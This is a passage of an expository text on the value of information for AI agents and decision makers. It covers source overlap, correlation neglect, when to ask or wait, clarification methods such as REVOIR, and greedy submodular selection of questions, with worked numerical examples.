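An agent rarely has a list of the cues a person uses, but it may have a record of the person's decisions. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that any information people use must show up in their decisions. They define "agent-complementary information value" as the expected payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees both a person's decision and a new signal, minus the expected payoff of one who sees only the decision. This is the conditional value v(A | B), where A is the new signal and B is the person's recorded decisions.

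The calculation needs a payoff function and a set of past cases that each contain the person's decision, the new signal and the true outcome. The analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the signal. For each case, the analyst finds the best action according to each model and looks up that action's payoff given the true outcome. The average gain in payoff from using the second model instead of the first estimates how much value the signal adds to the decision. Guo and colleagues advise testing the models on cases they weren't trained on and checking that their probabilities are accurate, since a model that had memorised its training cases would make the signal look too valuable.

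The researchers tested the method on 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them, while the other used only features that participants understood. By the new measure, an ideal user could gain about 75% more from the model with the disguised features. In the experiment, that model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When the researchers also highlighted where each model had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The measure ranked the two models correctly, but without the highlighting people gained little of the extra benefit it indicated was possible.

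The method also works with real records. In a test on chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues used blood tests as the true outcome and found that each of five AI models added information to radiologists' reports, and that the reports added information to each model. When people judged whether videos were fake, their own judgments contained about 15% of the value of all the available information, and an AI model's predictions contained about 65%. The judgments of people who had seen the predictions contained only about 30%, so they had failed to use much of the information in the predictions.

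A record of decisions can leave out some of what a person knows. A doctor who writes only "treat" may have been 60% or 99% sure, and a signal that only repeats the reasons for the doctor's confidence will seem to add something new. Recording a probability instead of a yes or no reduces this problem.

### How the estimates go wrong

Overlap is harder to deal with when it doesn't appear in the data. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their method covers only substitution and complementarity between observed signals. Suppose two people are each right 90% of the time about which version of a document the user wants. In one case in twenty, an out-of-date note misleads them both, and otherwise their errors are unrelated. This gives their errors a correlation of 0.47. If they agree, the odds that they are right are about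 16 to 1, compared with 81 to 1 if all their errors were independent. Asking more people who have read the note doesn't help, because most of them will still be wrong in that one case in twenty. An agent that had compared the two people's answers on only 20 past cases would have had a 36% chance of seeing no case in which the note misled them.

Small samples make overlap hard to estimate even without a hidden cause. In Kohli's study, the effective number stabilized after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. If two sources are each wrong in 5% of cases, 200 shared cases contain about ten errors from each. If those errors were independent, both sources would be wrong on the same case only 0.5 times on average, so one or two coincidences could greatly change the estimate. Separate accuracy records can't replace shared cases, because they don't show whether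 the sources were wrong on the same ones.

Errors in the reference answers also make sources look more alike than they are, because each one affects every source's measured error in the same way. Li and colleagues showed this by replacing the hundred human answers per item with five of them chosen at random. The measured variety of the 32 judges on MNLI fell from 4.24 to 3.35, although the judges' answers hadn't changed.

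Often nobody knows the right answers yet. A scientist can compare their predictions for hundreds of experiments with a language model's in an afternoon, but they have to run the experiments to find out who was right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when a person can be sure of gaining from the model's predictions without knowing the answers. If the model is at least somewhat informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, moving their predictions slightly towards the model's is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires the model to be more informative or the person less accurate, in proportion to the shared error. A person who knew exactly how the model's errors related to their own could benefit from any new information in its predictions.

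Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. The first figure probably overstates how much evidence the forecasters shared. On a yes-or-no question, two people who both say 50% make the same error, even if they relied on entirely different facts. Instructing the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.498, but the mean squared error of the combined forecast fell only from 0.154 to 0.153. Less correlated errors are useful only if the model's forecasts still contain information that the person lacks.

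### Taking agreement for corroboration

Even an agent that could find out about an overlap may ignore it. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied this habit, called correlation neglect, in "Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation" (2019). Participants in their experiments estimated an unknown number from the signals of four equally reliable computers, A to D. Some participants saw the four signals directly. Others saw A's signal and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. They knew how the averages were made, so they could work out the four original signals and give each a weight of one quarter. Averaging A's signal with the three averages instead gives A a weight of five eighths. If A reports 100 and the others report 0, the correct average is 25, but this method gives 62.5.

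Many participants made this mistake, and their estimates moved too far towards the repeated signal. Others corrected for the repetition almost fully. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals had a large effect. The main difficulty seems to have been noticing the repetition, which suggests that an agent should keep track of where each report came from.

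Amin and colleagues calculate what happens when a person treats the AI's report as independent. In the case with precisions of 1, 4 and 4 and half of the AI's cues shared, the report still lowers the person's expected squared error by 0.040, almost the full 0.042, but the person expects an error of 0.111 when the true figure is 0.160. This overconfidence is more serious than the loss of accuracy, because it can lead an agent to skip a check it needs. With greater overlap, advice can increase the error. If the AI repeats the human's own estimate, counting it twice raises the expected squared error from 0.200 to 0.210. In this model, advice always helps a person who neglects correlation if λ is below 0.5. Above that, it helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), so weak advice is most likely to harm experts who have already seen the same evidence.

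An agent can guard against shared bias by treating it as a possible explanation whenever its sources agree. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) does this for data labelling. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers, and two AI judges approve the choice. The label may be right, or all three may favour long answers. JABER tracks the probability of each combination of label (right or wrong) and bias (active or inactive), and updates these probabilities after every judgment. It then accepts the label, has another judge review it, gets a fresh label, sends the case to an arbitrator or leaves it unresolved.

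Yang and colleagues prove that if a bias makes judges approve a wrong label more often than not, a system that assumes independence will become certain of that label as approvals accumulate. JABER's belief behaves differently. Take the case where biased judges approve a wrong label exactly as often as unbiased judges approve a right one. If the system starts out 70% sure of the label and gives the bias a 30% chance of being active, its confidence settles at

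(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%,

however many more reviews it buys. Further reviews of the same kind are then worth nothing, and the system needs a source that the bias affects differently, such as a fresh label from somebody who hasn't seen the original.

In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, JABER's losses were 4.65% lower on average than those of a version that tracked the label and the bias separately. In one setting with heavy penalties for errors, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, against 15.2% for a system that assumed independence. When penalties were low, it sometimes accepted more wrong labels than that system because avoiding them would have increased its total losses. In a test with real language models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, JABER made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than the version that tracked the label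 and the bias separately. The simulations drew their judgments from the same model of bias that JABER assumes, with its settings known in advance. In practice, someone has to specify the possible biases and how strongly each affects every kind of judge, and JABER can't account for a bias that isn't listed.

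## Allowing for information that will arrive later

A measure of overlap captures how much of an answer another source would also supply, but not when that source would supply it. In the earlier file example, the agent could read the file at once, so it had no reason to ask first. If the file arrives late, the agent needs something else to act on until then.

Suppose the document earns its payoff over ten days. The right version earns 10 for each day it is in use, the wrong one earns nothing, and the agent can switch versions for free. As before, the user's answer is right 90% of the time and asking costs 20. The file arrives after d days and shows which version is right in 60% of cases.

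Until the file arrives, an agent that has asked earns 9 a day on average and one that is guessing earns 5, so the answer is worth 4 a day. After that, an agent with both sources earns 9.6 a day and an agent with only the file earns 8, so the answer adds 1.6 a day. Compared with never asking, asking at once gains

4d + 1.6(10 − d) − 20 = 2.4d − 4.

The agent could instead start with a guess, wait for the file, and ask only if the file leaves the matter open. That happens in 40% of cases, and the answer is then worth 4 for each remaining day. Compared with never asking, this plan gains

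0.4 × [4(10 − d) − 20] = 8 − 1.6d.

The two plans are equally good if the file takes three days. The table gives the total payoff of each plan after the cost of asking.

| File arrives after | Ask at once | Wait, and ask only if necessary | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 76.0 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 day | 75.4 | 83.4 | 77.0 |
| 3 days | 74.2 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Under the one-step calculation, the answer is worth 40 and the agent asks at once in every row. This is right if the file is more than three days away, but it leaves the agent 8 worse off if the file is due tomorrow. The correct value lies between the two from the earlier example. An early answer has its standalone value until the other source reports and its conditional value afterwards, so here it is worth 40 × d/10 + 16 × (10 − d)/10.

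There is a quicker way to find the three-day limit. Waiting saves the fee of 20 whenever the file makes the question unnecessary, which is a saving of 12 on average, and it costs 4 a day. The agent should therefore wait if

(chance that the later source settles the matter) × (cost of asking) > (standalone value per day) × (days of delay).

A large overlap does not by itself justify waiting. If the question cost only 2, waiting would save 1.2 on average, and the agent should ask unless the file was due within about seven hours. The rule also applies only if the question will still be worth asking should the file turn out not to help, which in this example means the file must arrive within five days.

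The file's value depends in turn on what it costs to ask the user. *The Value of Sequential Information* points out that an early observation also helps a decision maker choose whether to pay for more information. If the file is available at once and asking costs 20, an agent that would otherwise ask gains 18 from the file, because its payoff rises from 70 to 88. The file would add only 6 if asking were free, and its full standalone value of 30 if asking cost 40.

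In Chopra's model, an investor can buy a market report before or after a central bank's announcement. Today's price equals the most that the report is worth to an investor who expects the announcement, so buying today brings no profit, and waiting is never worse if delay has no cost. The seller sets the later price without allowing for the overlap between the report and the announcement. If the overlap is so large that the report will then cost more than it is worth, whatever the outcome of the announcement, an investor who waits won't buy it. Waiting then brings no profit either, so even a small cost of delay makes it better to buy today.

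### When the file may not come, or the first choice is hard to undo

A file that never arrives is no more useful than one that doesn't settle the matter. If the file has only a 50% chance of arriving on its due date and otherwise never arrives, waiting saves 6 on average instead of 12, so the agent should wait at most a day and a half.

Often the agent doesn't know the date either, and the case for waiting weakens with each day that nothing arrives. Suppose there is a 75% chance that someone has sent the file, and that a sent file has a 50% chance of arriving each day until it comes. Waiting one more day costs 4 and saves 12 on average if the file comes, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of arrival that day is above one third. On the first day the chance is 37.5%, so the agent should wait. If nothing comes, the probability that anyone sent the file falls to 60% and the chance of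 arrival on the second day falls to 30%, so the agent should now ask.

Free switching also favours waiting, because it lets the agent guess in the meantime. If each switch costs 5, an agent that guesses and waits has to switch in half of cases, while one that asks first has to switch only in the 6% of cases where the file shows that the user's answer was wrong. The switching cost therefore shortens the longest worthwhile wait from three days to about two and a half.

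Now suppose the agent can send only one version of the document and can never replace it. If it has to send the document today, the file will arrive too late to help, and the answer has its full standalone value of 40. If it can wait, it earns nothing until it sends the document, but it can still use the file. Asking and sending today earns 70. If the file is due tomorrow, waiting a day and asking only if necessary earns 9 × 9.6 − 8 = 78.4. The option to wait is therefore worth 8.4, and it loses its value if the file takes more than about 1.9 days. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described a gain of this kind in 1974, for decisions about whether to irreversibly develop natural land.

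Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, study a buyer choosing between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. The buyer can pay for information such as reviews before choosing, and can learn more accurate information by using the new product. If the buyer can return the product, they spend less effort researching it beforehand. They make the first choice sooner when the return fee is low, and are more inclined to choose the familiar product when it is high.

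### Corrections as a later source

A user who can correct mistakes is also a source of later information. Suppose the user always notices and corrects a wrong version, and each correction costs 20, the same as answering a question. Guessing leads to a correction half the time, so its average cost is 10. Asking first costs 20, plus an average of 2 because the user's first answer is sometimes wrong. Guessing is therefore better unless a wrong version does more than 30 of harm before it is corrected.

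Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a method for language-model assistants called REVOIR. At each turn, the model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then estimates the value of acting as

expected score − cost of the message + (chance of a correction) × (expected score after the correction − cost of the correction).

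REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the weight of the most likely meaning. To value a question, it simulates the user's reply under each possible meaning, updates the weights, calculates the value of acting after that reply, and subtracts a penalty for the question and the reply. It asks only if the best question has a higher value than acting now. In the first test, messages carry no penalty up to a word limit set by the user. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching the highest possible score for an answer at twice the limit.

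The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in a film that several studios have remade. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played a user with one meaning in mind and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and uses "clarifications" to mean questions plus corrections.

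| Method | Questions, corrections not allowed | Clarifications, corrections allowed | Score, not allowed | Score, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 2.24 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, middle word limit | 4.43 | 3.54 | 0.551 | 0.567 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.57 | 3.85 | 0.553 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, middle word limit | 6.88 | 8.13 | 0.523 | 0.568 |
| Asking until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 11.86 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
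| ReAct (step-by-step reasoning) | 3.80 | 5.09 | 0.541 | 0.568 |

REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total once the user could correct it. The total fell at six of the seven word limits and rose at the lowest, where the assistant had asked little before. With corrections allowed, several methods gave equally good answers, so REVOIR's advantage was that it interrupted the user less. The contrast may depend on the model. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the model almost stopped asking questions when it expected corrections, under every method except information gain.

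An assistant can also avoid asking a clarifying question by answering for several possible meanings at once. Given some time to reason, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than with any method that let it ask. It tended to list the answer for each possible meaning, and the scoring did not penalise length.

The second test was ADAPT, in which an agent plans household tasks, such as making breakfast, for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The agent's plan was final, so this test provides no evidence about corrections. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions on this task, and needed roughly a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh as many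 questions.

REVOIR is still a one-step method, apart from allowing for one correction. The users in both tests were simulated, and a small check suggests that real people would correct less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to judge whether the assistant's last answer in a conversation would have satisfied them. These judges accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and 6 of those 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An agent that relies on corrections should allow for mistakes that the user doesn't correct.

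### How the value of an answer changes during a long task

In the ten-day example, an answer loses value steadily because fewer days remain. In a long task, it may lose value faster, because later steps build on earlier ones. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ (value at the start) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. The limit treats those actions as impossible to undo.

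To measure the decline, Gulati and colleagues gave language-model agents 84 task descriptions with some information missing and did not let them ask questions. The missing information concerned either the goal, such as the format of the result, or an input, such as which database to use. The researchers supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it usually needed with full instructions. In other runs they supplied it at the start or not at all. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts, on a set of short tasks with software tools (MCP-Atlas) and a set of programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro).

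| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | From the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

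Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while information about inputs remains useful until about 50%. The conclusion about goals is based on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal after 90% of the run still raised success from 46% to 71%. On a third set of tasks, simulated office work, the agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference. The contrast between goals and inputs is also weaker than it sounds, since on MCP-Atlas both kinds of information lost about three quarters of their early benefit between 10% and 30% of the run. Each figure comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

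An answer can lose value in such an experiment because the agent has already found the same fact elsewhere, or because it has already done work that it can't undo. Only the first is overlap. In one MCP-Atlas task that didn't specify which table held the customer records, agents searched the database and eventually found the right one. In a task that didn't specify the output format, they produced the wrong format, and the correction came too late.

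The results for goals on MCP-Atlas suggest that finished work mattered more there. Agents succeeded only half as often without help as with full instructions, and the two rates would have been about equal if agents had usually found the missing goal in time. The experiment still can't measure the overlap, because the 40% of tasks that agents completed without the information may include some where they found it, some where they guessed correctly and some where they didn't need it. To separate these, a researcher could record what the agent believed just before it received the answer, or let it start again with its notes but none of its finished work.

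Gulati and colleagues also ran three models from 2025 through 100 sessions each of the simulated office work, letting them ask questions whenever they chose. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions would have come too late in tasks where early information about the goal matters as much as it did on MCP-Atlas.

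### Trials that other research will overtake

Health economists face the same problem when they decide whether a clinical trial is worth funding. They usually estimate the value of the trial's results for each patient and multiply it by the number of patients whose treatment the results could improve. That number depends on when the results arrive and how long they remain useful. Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan pointed out in "Time and Expected Value of Sample Information Wait for No Patient" (2008) that the count should exclude everyone treated before the results are available, whether or not they took part in the trial.

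Suppose better evidence about two treatments would be worth $1 million a year for ten years, and a trial to obtain it would cost $5 million. The results would be worth $10 million if they were available today, but the trial takes three years, so they are worth $7 million. Now suppose a trial in another country will report after five years, and from then on the first trial's results will add only 40% of their original benefit. They are then worth $1 million a year for two years and $0.4 million a year for five, or $4 million in total, which is less than the trial costs. If a new treatment also replaces both existing ones after seven years, the total falls to $2.8 million.

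Analysts often allow for such events by counting the benefits over a fixed number of years. "The Half-Life of Truth" (2008), by Zoë Philips, Karl Claxton and Stephen Palmer, treats this fixed period as a stand-in for changes in prices, new treatments and further research. Modelling those changes directly is better because they don't all reduce the trial's value. A price cut, for example, can turn a clear choice between treatments into a close one, which makes evidence about them more valuable.

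Adopting a treatment can also prevent the later information from arriving. Once a treatment is in general use, patients may refuse to join a trial in which they might not receive it. A health system that expects this should count the lost evidence as a disadvantage of adopting the treatment now.

### Repeated observations

When a source reports repeatedly, an agent valuing one report has to allow for later reports from the same source. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, consider the owner of a structure such as a bridge, who repeatedly decides whether to repair it and could add a sensor to the routine inspections. They value today's sensor reading under two assumptions. The "pessimistic" value assumes that the sensor will never report again, and the "optimistic" value assumes that it will report at every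 later step, whether or not the owner takes today's reading. The names refer to the outlook for future information, and the pessimistic value is the higher of the two if the readings are substitutes.

The value of the whole series follows from the optimistic values. Imagine first taking away today's reading while keeping all the later ones, which costs the owner today's optimistic value. Then take away the later readings as well, which costs the value of a series that starts tomorrow. If the owner would follow the same rule for repairs with or without the sensor, this gives

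value of the series today = optimistic value today + γ × expected value of the series tomorrow,

where γ is the discount applied to each step of delay. Repeating the calculation shows that the series is worth the discounted sum of its optimistic values. Adding up the pessimistic values instead would count the same information several times if the readings overlapped. If the sensor changes the owner's rule for repairs, the formula needs a further term for the effect of that change.

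Li and Pozzi also show that a reading can have a negative value if the owner can't choose the response. Suppose the law requires an expensive repair whenever the estimated probability of failure passes a threshold, but the owner would accept a higher risk. If the current estimate is just below the threshold, the owner may pay to avoid a free reading that could push it over. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes the agent can choose whichever action it thinks best.

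An answer can also go out of date. Suppose the user has a 5% chance on each of the ten days of starting to prefer the other version. The user's answer is right 90% of the time on the first day, but only 79% three days later. Its standalone value over the ten days falls from 40 to about 26. A later source that reports the user's current wishes then adds more, because the early answer duplicates less of its information.

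*Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) studies an observer who tracks a changing state, such as the location of a submarine, and must predict it on a final day. Each day the observer names one possible state and learns only whether it is the current one. If each state's probability before the observer looks is the same every day, starting earlier never makes the best prediction worse. The benefit of extra looks also shrinks quickly. With four possible states and payoffs between 0 and 1, ten looks bring the observer within 0.06 of the best result that any number of looks could achieve.

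In this setting, once another look adds nothing, no later look will either. An agent can't apply that rule to answers that may be wrong. In the earlier example of three people who are each right 90% of the time, the second answer added nothing, but the second and third together added 7.2.

If the probabilities are still changing, observing for longer can leave the observer worse off. In one of Shaiderman and Solan's examples there are two states, and the first has a probability of 2/3 at the start. From one day to the next, the first state persists with probability 2/3, and the second changes into the first with probability 1/2. An observer who has to predict at once is right 67% of the time. One who observes for a day and predicts on the next is right 61% of the time, and with more days the figure falls towards 60%. The loss comes from predicting a later, less predictable day, not from the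 observations, which the observer could ignore. The observations can't make up for the loss in this example because, whatever they show, the first state is always at least as good a prediction as the second. An agent deciding whether to ask now or wait for more information should therefore also allow for how much the facts may change before it acts.

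## Choosing a set of questions in advance

Sometimes an agent has to send all its questions before it gets any answers. A researcher may be able to mail a questionnaire only once, and a company that pays people to label data usually sends them many items at a time. The agent can't use early answers to decide which later questions to drop, so it has to account for overlap between questions when it draws up the list.

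Ranking questions by standalone value doesn't account for overlap. Suppose an agent can send two questions. Two colleagues know the same fact, which is worth 10 to the agent, and a third knows an unrelated fact worth 7. If the agent picks the two questions with the highest standalone values, it gets the same fact twice, for a total value of 10. Under the greedy rule, the agent repeatedly picks the question that adds the most value to those already chosen. It first picks one of the questions worth 10. The duplicate would then add nothing, so it picks the unrelated question, which adds 7, for a total of 17.

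To follow the greedy rule, the agent needs the conditional value of each remaining question given the ones already on its list. It hasn't seen the answers to those questions, so it has to average over what they might be. This is still far less work than comparing every possible list. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 questions from 100, but the agent has to value at most 955 sets.

### How close the greedy rule comes to the best set

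A value function v is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T, and every question x outside T,

v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {x}) − v(T).

In other words, a question never adds more to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher studied such functions in "An Analysis of Approximations for Maximizing Submodular Set Functions" (1978). They assumed that the empty set is worth 0 and that adding an item never lowers the total. Then k items chosen by the greedy rule are worth at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k times as much as the best set of k items. This fraction is 75% for two items and 65% for ten, and never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

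For the proof, let OPT be the value of the best set of k questions, and let v(S) be the value of the greedy list S at any stage. If the agent added the best set to S, the total value would be at least OPT. If it added those questions one at a time, submodularity implies that each would contribute no more than it would if it were the only one added to S. The k individual contributions to S therefore sum to at least OPT − v(S), so at least one of them is no smaller than (OPT − v(S))/k. The greedy rule picks the question with the largest contribution, so each step reduces the gap between OPT and v(S) by at least a fraction 1/k. The gap starts at OPT, and after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, which is always less than 37% of OPT.

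The greedy rule can miss the best set of questions even in a small case. Suppose question A reveals facts 1, 2, 3 and 4, question B reveals 1, 2 and 5, and question C reveals 3, 4 and 6. Each fact is worth 1, and the agent can send two questions. The greedy rule picks A first because it reveals the most facts, and then B or C adds only one new fact, for a total of 5. B and C together reveal all six. The greedy total is 83% of the best possible, which is above the guaranteed 75%.

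An agent can also use the argument in the proof to check its own list, S. The best set of k questions can't be worth more than v(S) plus the k largest amounts that individual questions could still add to S. If the agent has chosen A and B, C would add 1 and the other questions would add nothing, so no pair can be worth more than 5 + 1 = 6. The agent therefore knows that its list is worth at least 83% of the maximum, even though it hasn't found the better pair. In general, according to *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), no method that works by looking up the values of sets can guarantee more than 63% in a practical amount of time.

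### Questions with different costs

When questions have different costs and the agent has a fixed budget, the natural rule of choosing the question with the largest gain per unit of cost can perform very badly. Suppose the budget is 10, one question costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 10 and is worth 10. The rule picks the first question, which leaves too little to buy the second, so the agent gets 2 instead of 10. If the second question's cost and value grew in proportion, along with the budget, the loss would grow without limit.

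The standard remedy is to use whichever is worth more, the greedy list or the best single question. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* that this method guarantees about 42.9% of the best value and can't guarantee more. This requires the agent to skip any question that doesn't fit and continue down the list. If the agent stops at the first question that doesn't fit, the guarantee drops to 35.8%. The table compares the options for a submodular value function.

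| Method | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Gain per unit of cost alone | None |
| Better of that list and one question, stopping at the first that doesn't fit | 35.8% |
| Better of that list and one question, skipping any that don't fit | 42.9% |
| Trying the best extra question at every stage of the greedy list | 50% |
| Completing every possible starting set of three questions | 63.2% |

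Maxim Sviridenko developed the last method in 2004, and *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* applies it to choosing observations. The method's running time there grows with the fifth power of the number of questions, while a simpler method with a weaker guarantee has a running time that grows with the square.

The worst case for the 42.9% method resembles a problem that can occur in practice. Suppose the best plan consists of two long interviews, each taking about 46% of the budget, and one short question. Many cheap questions are also available, and each would reveal a small part of what the interviews would, at a slightly better rate. The greedy rule selects these until too little of the budget remains for either interview, and the rest of what the interviews would have revealed is lost. Such failures require at least one expensive question. Baliga and colleagues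 show that if no question costs more than a share δ of the budget, choosing by gain per unit of cost guarantees at least 1 − e^−(1−δ) of the best plan's value without any further check. When δ is a tenth, the guarantee is 59%.

These percentages apply to value before costs. If the best list is worth 100 and costs 60, a list that costs the same and is worth 63 has a net value of only 3, compared with 40 for the best.

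### When the guarantee applies

Free information cannot hurt on average, so adding a question never lowers the value of a list to an agent that updates correctly. Whether the value is submodular is less certain. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* proves that information gain is submodular if the observations are conditionally independent given the unknowns. Under that assumption, an observation x adds the following amount to a set S of observations about unknowns U:

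H(x | S) − H(x | U).

The first term is the agent's remaining uncertainty about x after seeing S, which on average can only fall as S grows. The second is the noise in x itself, which, given conditional independence, doesn't depend on what else the agent observes. The difference therefore shrinks as S grows. Without conditional independence the result can fail, as in the XOR case.

The second term also matters in practice. A common shortcut leaves it out and picks the observations that are individually most uncertain. In a test with temperature sensors in a research laboratory, this shortcut tended to place sensors at the edges of the area, where part of their range was wasted. Five sensors chosen by information gain predicted temperatures across the building more accurately than 20 chosen by the shortcut. On data from 77 highway traffic detectors, sets chosen by the shortcut carried slightly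 less information on average than sets chosen at random.

Decision value is different, as Krause and Guestrin showed in a later paper. In their counterexample, as with the two 70% sources discussed earlier, the agent needs both reports before it has a reason to act. The counterexample uses a naive Bayes model, in which observations are independent given a single unknown cause. The agent earns 1 for labelling an item correctly, loses 3 for labelling it wrongly and gets 0 for declining. Each of two observations is right 75% of the time, so one alone is worth 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. Both are right in 9 cases out of 16 and both are wrong in 1, so the pair is worth 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 0.375.

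The information an answer adds and the expected payoff it adds can diverge widely, as they do with the three people who are each right 90% of the time about which version of a document the user wants. Each successive answer adds less information (0.53, 0.21 and 0.12 bits), but the same answers add 40, 0 and 7.2 to the expected payoff.

The greedy rule can do badly when value isn't submodular. Suppose Krause and Guestrin's example also includes an unrelated question worth 0.01, and the agent can send two questions. Neither of the original observations adds anything by itself, so the greedy rule picks the unrelated question first. Neither adds anything to that question either, so the agent ends up with 0.01 instead of the 0.375 it would get from the two observations together. If the sources are substitutes in Chen and Waggoner's sense for the decision at hand, the 63% guarantee holds for decision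 value too. Otherwise, they prove that an algorithm that guarantees any fixed share of the best value may have to evaluate a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of sources.

### Weaker guarantees

Between these extremes, the agent can measure how far its problem departs from submodularity. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) defines the submodularity ratio γ for this purpose. For a list L and a group of further items, the sum of what each item would contribute to L by itself is divided by what the whole group would contribute. γ is the lowest value of this fraction over the relevant lists and groups. It is at least 1 for a submodular function and low if some items are worth much more together than separately.

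The earlier proof needs only one change. The separate contributions of the sources in the best set now sum to at least γ times the remaining gap, so each greedy step closes at least γ/k of that gap, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^−γ. In the earlier decision with two 70% sources and a loss of 20 in bad conditions, each source alone was worth 0.50 and both together were worth 1.55, so the fraction for that pair is 1.00/1.55 = 0.65. If no group in a larger pool of sources had a lower fraction, the greedy rule would be guaranteed to achieve at least 48% of the best value. In Krause and Guestrin's example, γ is 0, so the guarantee is also 0.

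Das and Kempe developed the ratio for choosing the regression variables that together explain the most variation in an outcome. They found that it remained well above zero on real data even when the variables were highly correlated, which helps to explain why the greedy rule often works well there. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) notes that similar guarantees hold for any function whose ratio stays clear of zero. The ratio can be hard for an agent to compute, because finding the lowest fraction can mean checking a huge number of groups.

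More accurate answers can also restore diminishing returns. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) considers an agent that takes noisy measurements of several options and then picks the one that looks best. With two options that look equally good at first and have unrelated values, the value of measurements is submodular. If one option looks better at first, a few noisy measurements may not be enough to change the agent's choice, so the value of each further measurement can rise before it falls.

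For example, suppose the agent's estimates of the two options differ by 1, its uncertainty about each has variance 1, and each measurement has an error variance of 4. After z measurements of each option, the expected shift in the difference between the estimates has variance 2z/(4 + z). By Wang and Powell's formula, measurements of one option make measurements of the other more valuable while this variance is below the squared gap between the estimates, which is 1 here. The variance reaches 1 when the agent has measured each option four times. The agent should therefore consider measurements in bundles. Bundling also works in the labelling example, if the agent knows which questions belong together. An agent that lists the two observations as a single item worth 0.375 will choose them ahead of the distraction.

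### Batch active learning

The main practical test of these ideas comes from active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label for its training. Developers usually request labels in batches because retraining after every label is slow and labelers, such as medical specialists reading scans, can't easily label one example and then wait for the next.

A common score for examples, called BALD, is the information gain from a label y about the model's parameters ω, the numbers that training adjusts:

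H(y) − E[H(y | ω)].

The score is high when the model's overall prediction of the label is uncertain but each plausible setting of its parameters predicts a label with high confidence. The settings must then disagree, so learning the label would show which are wrong.

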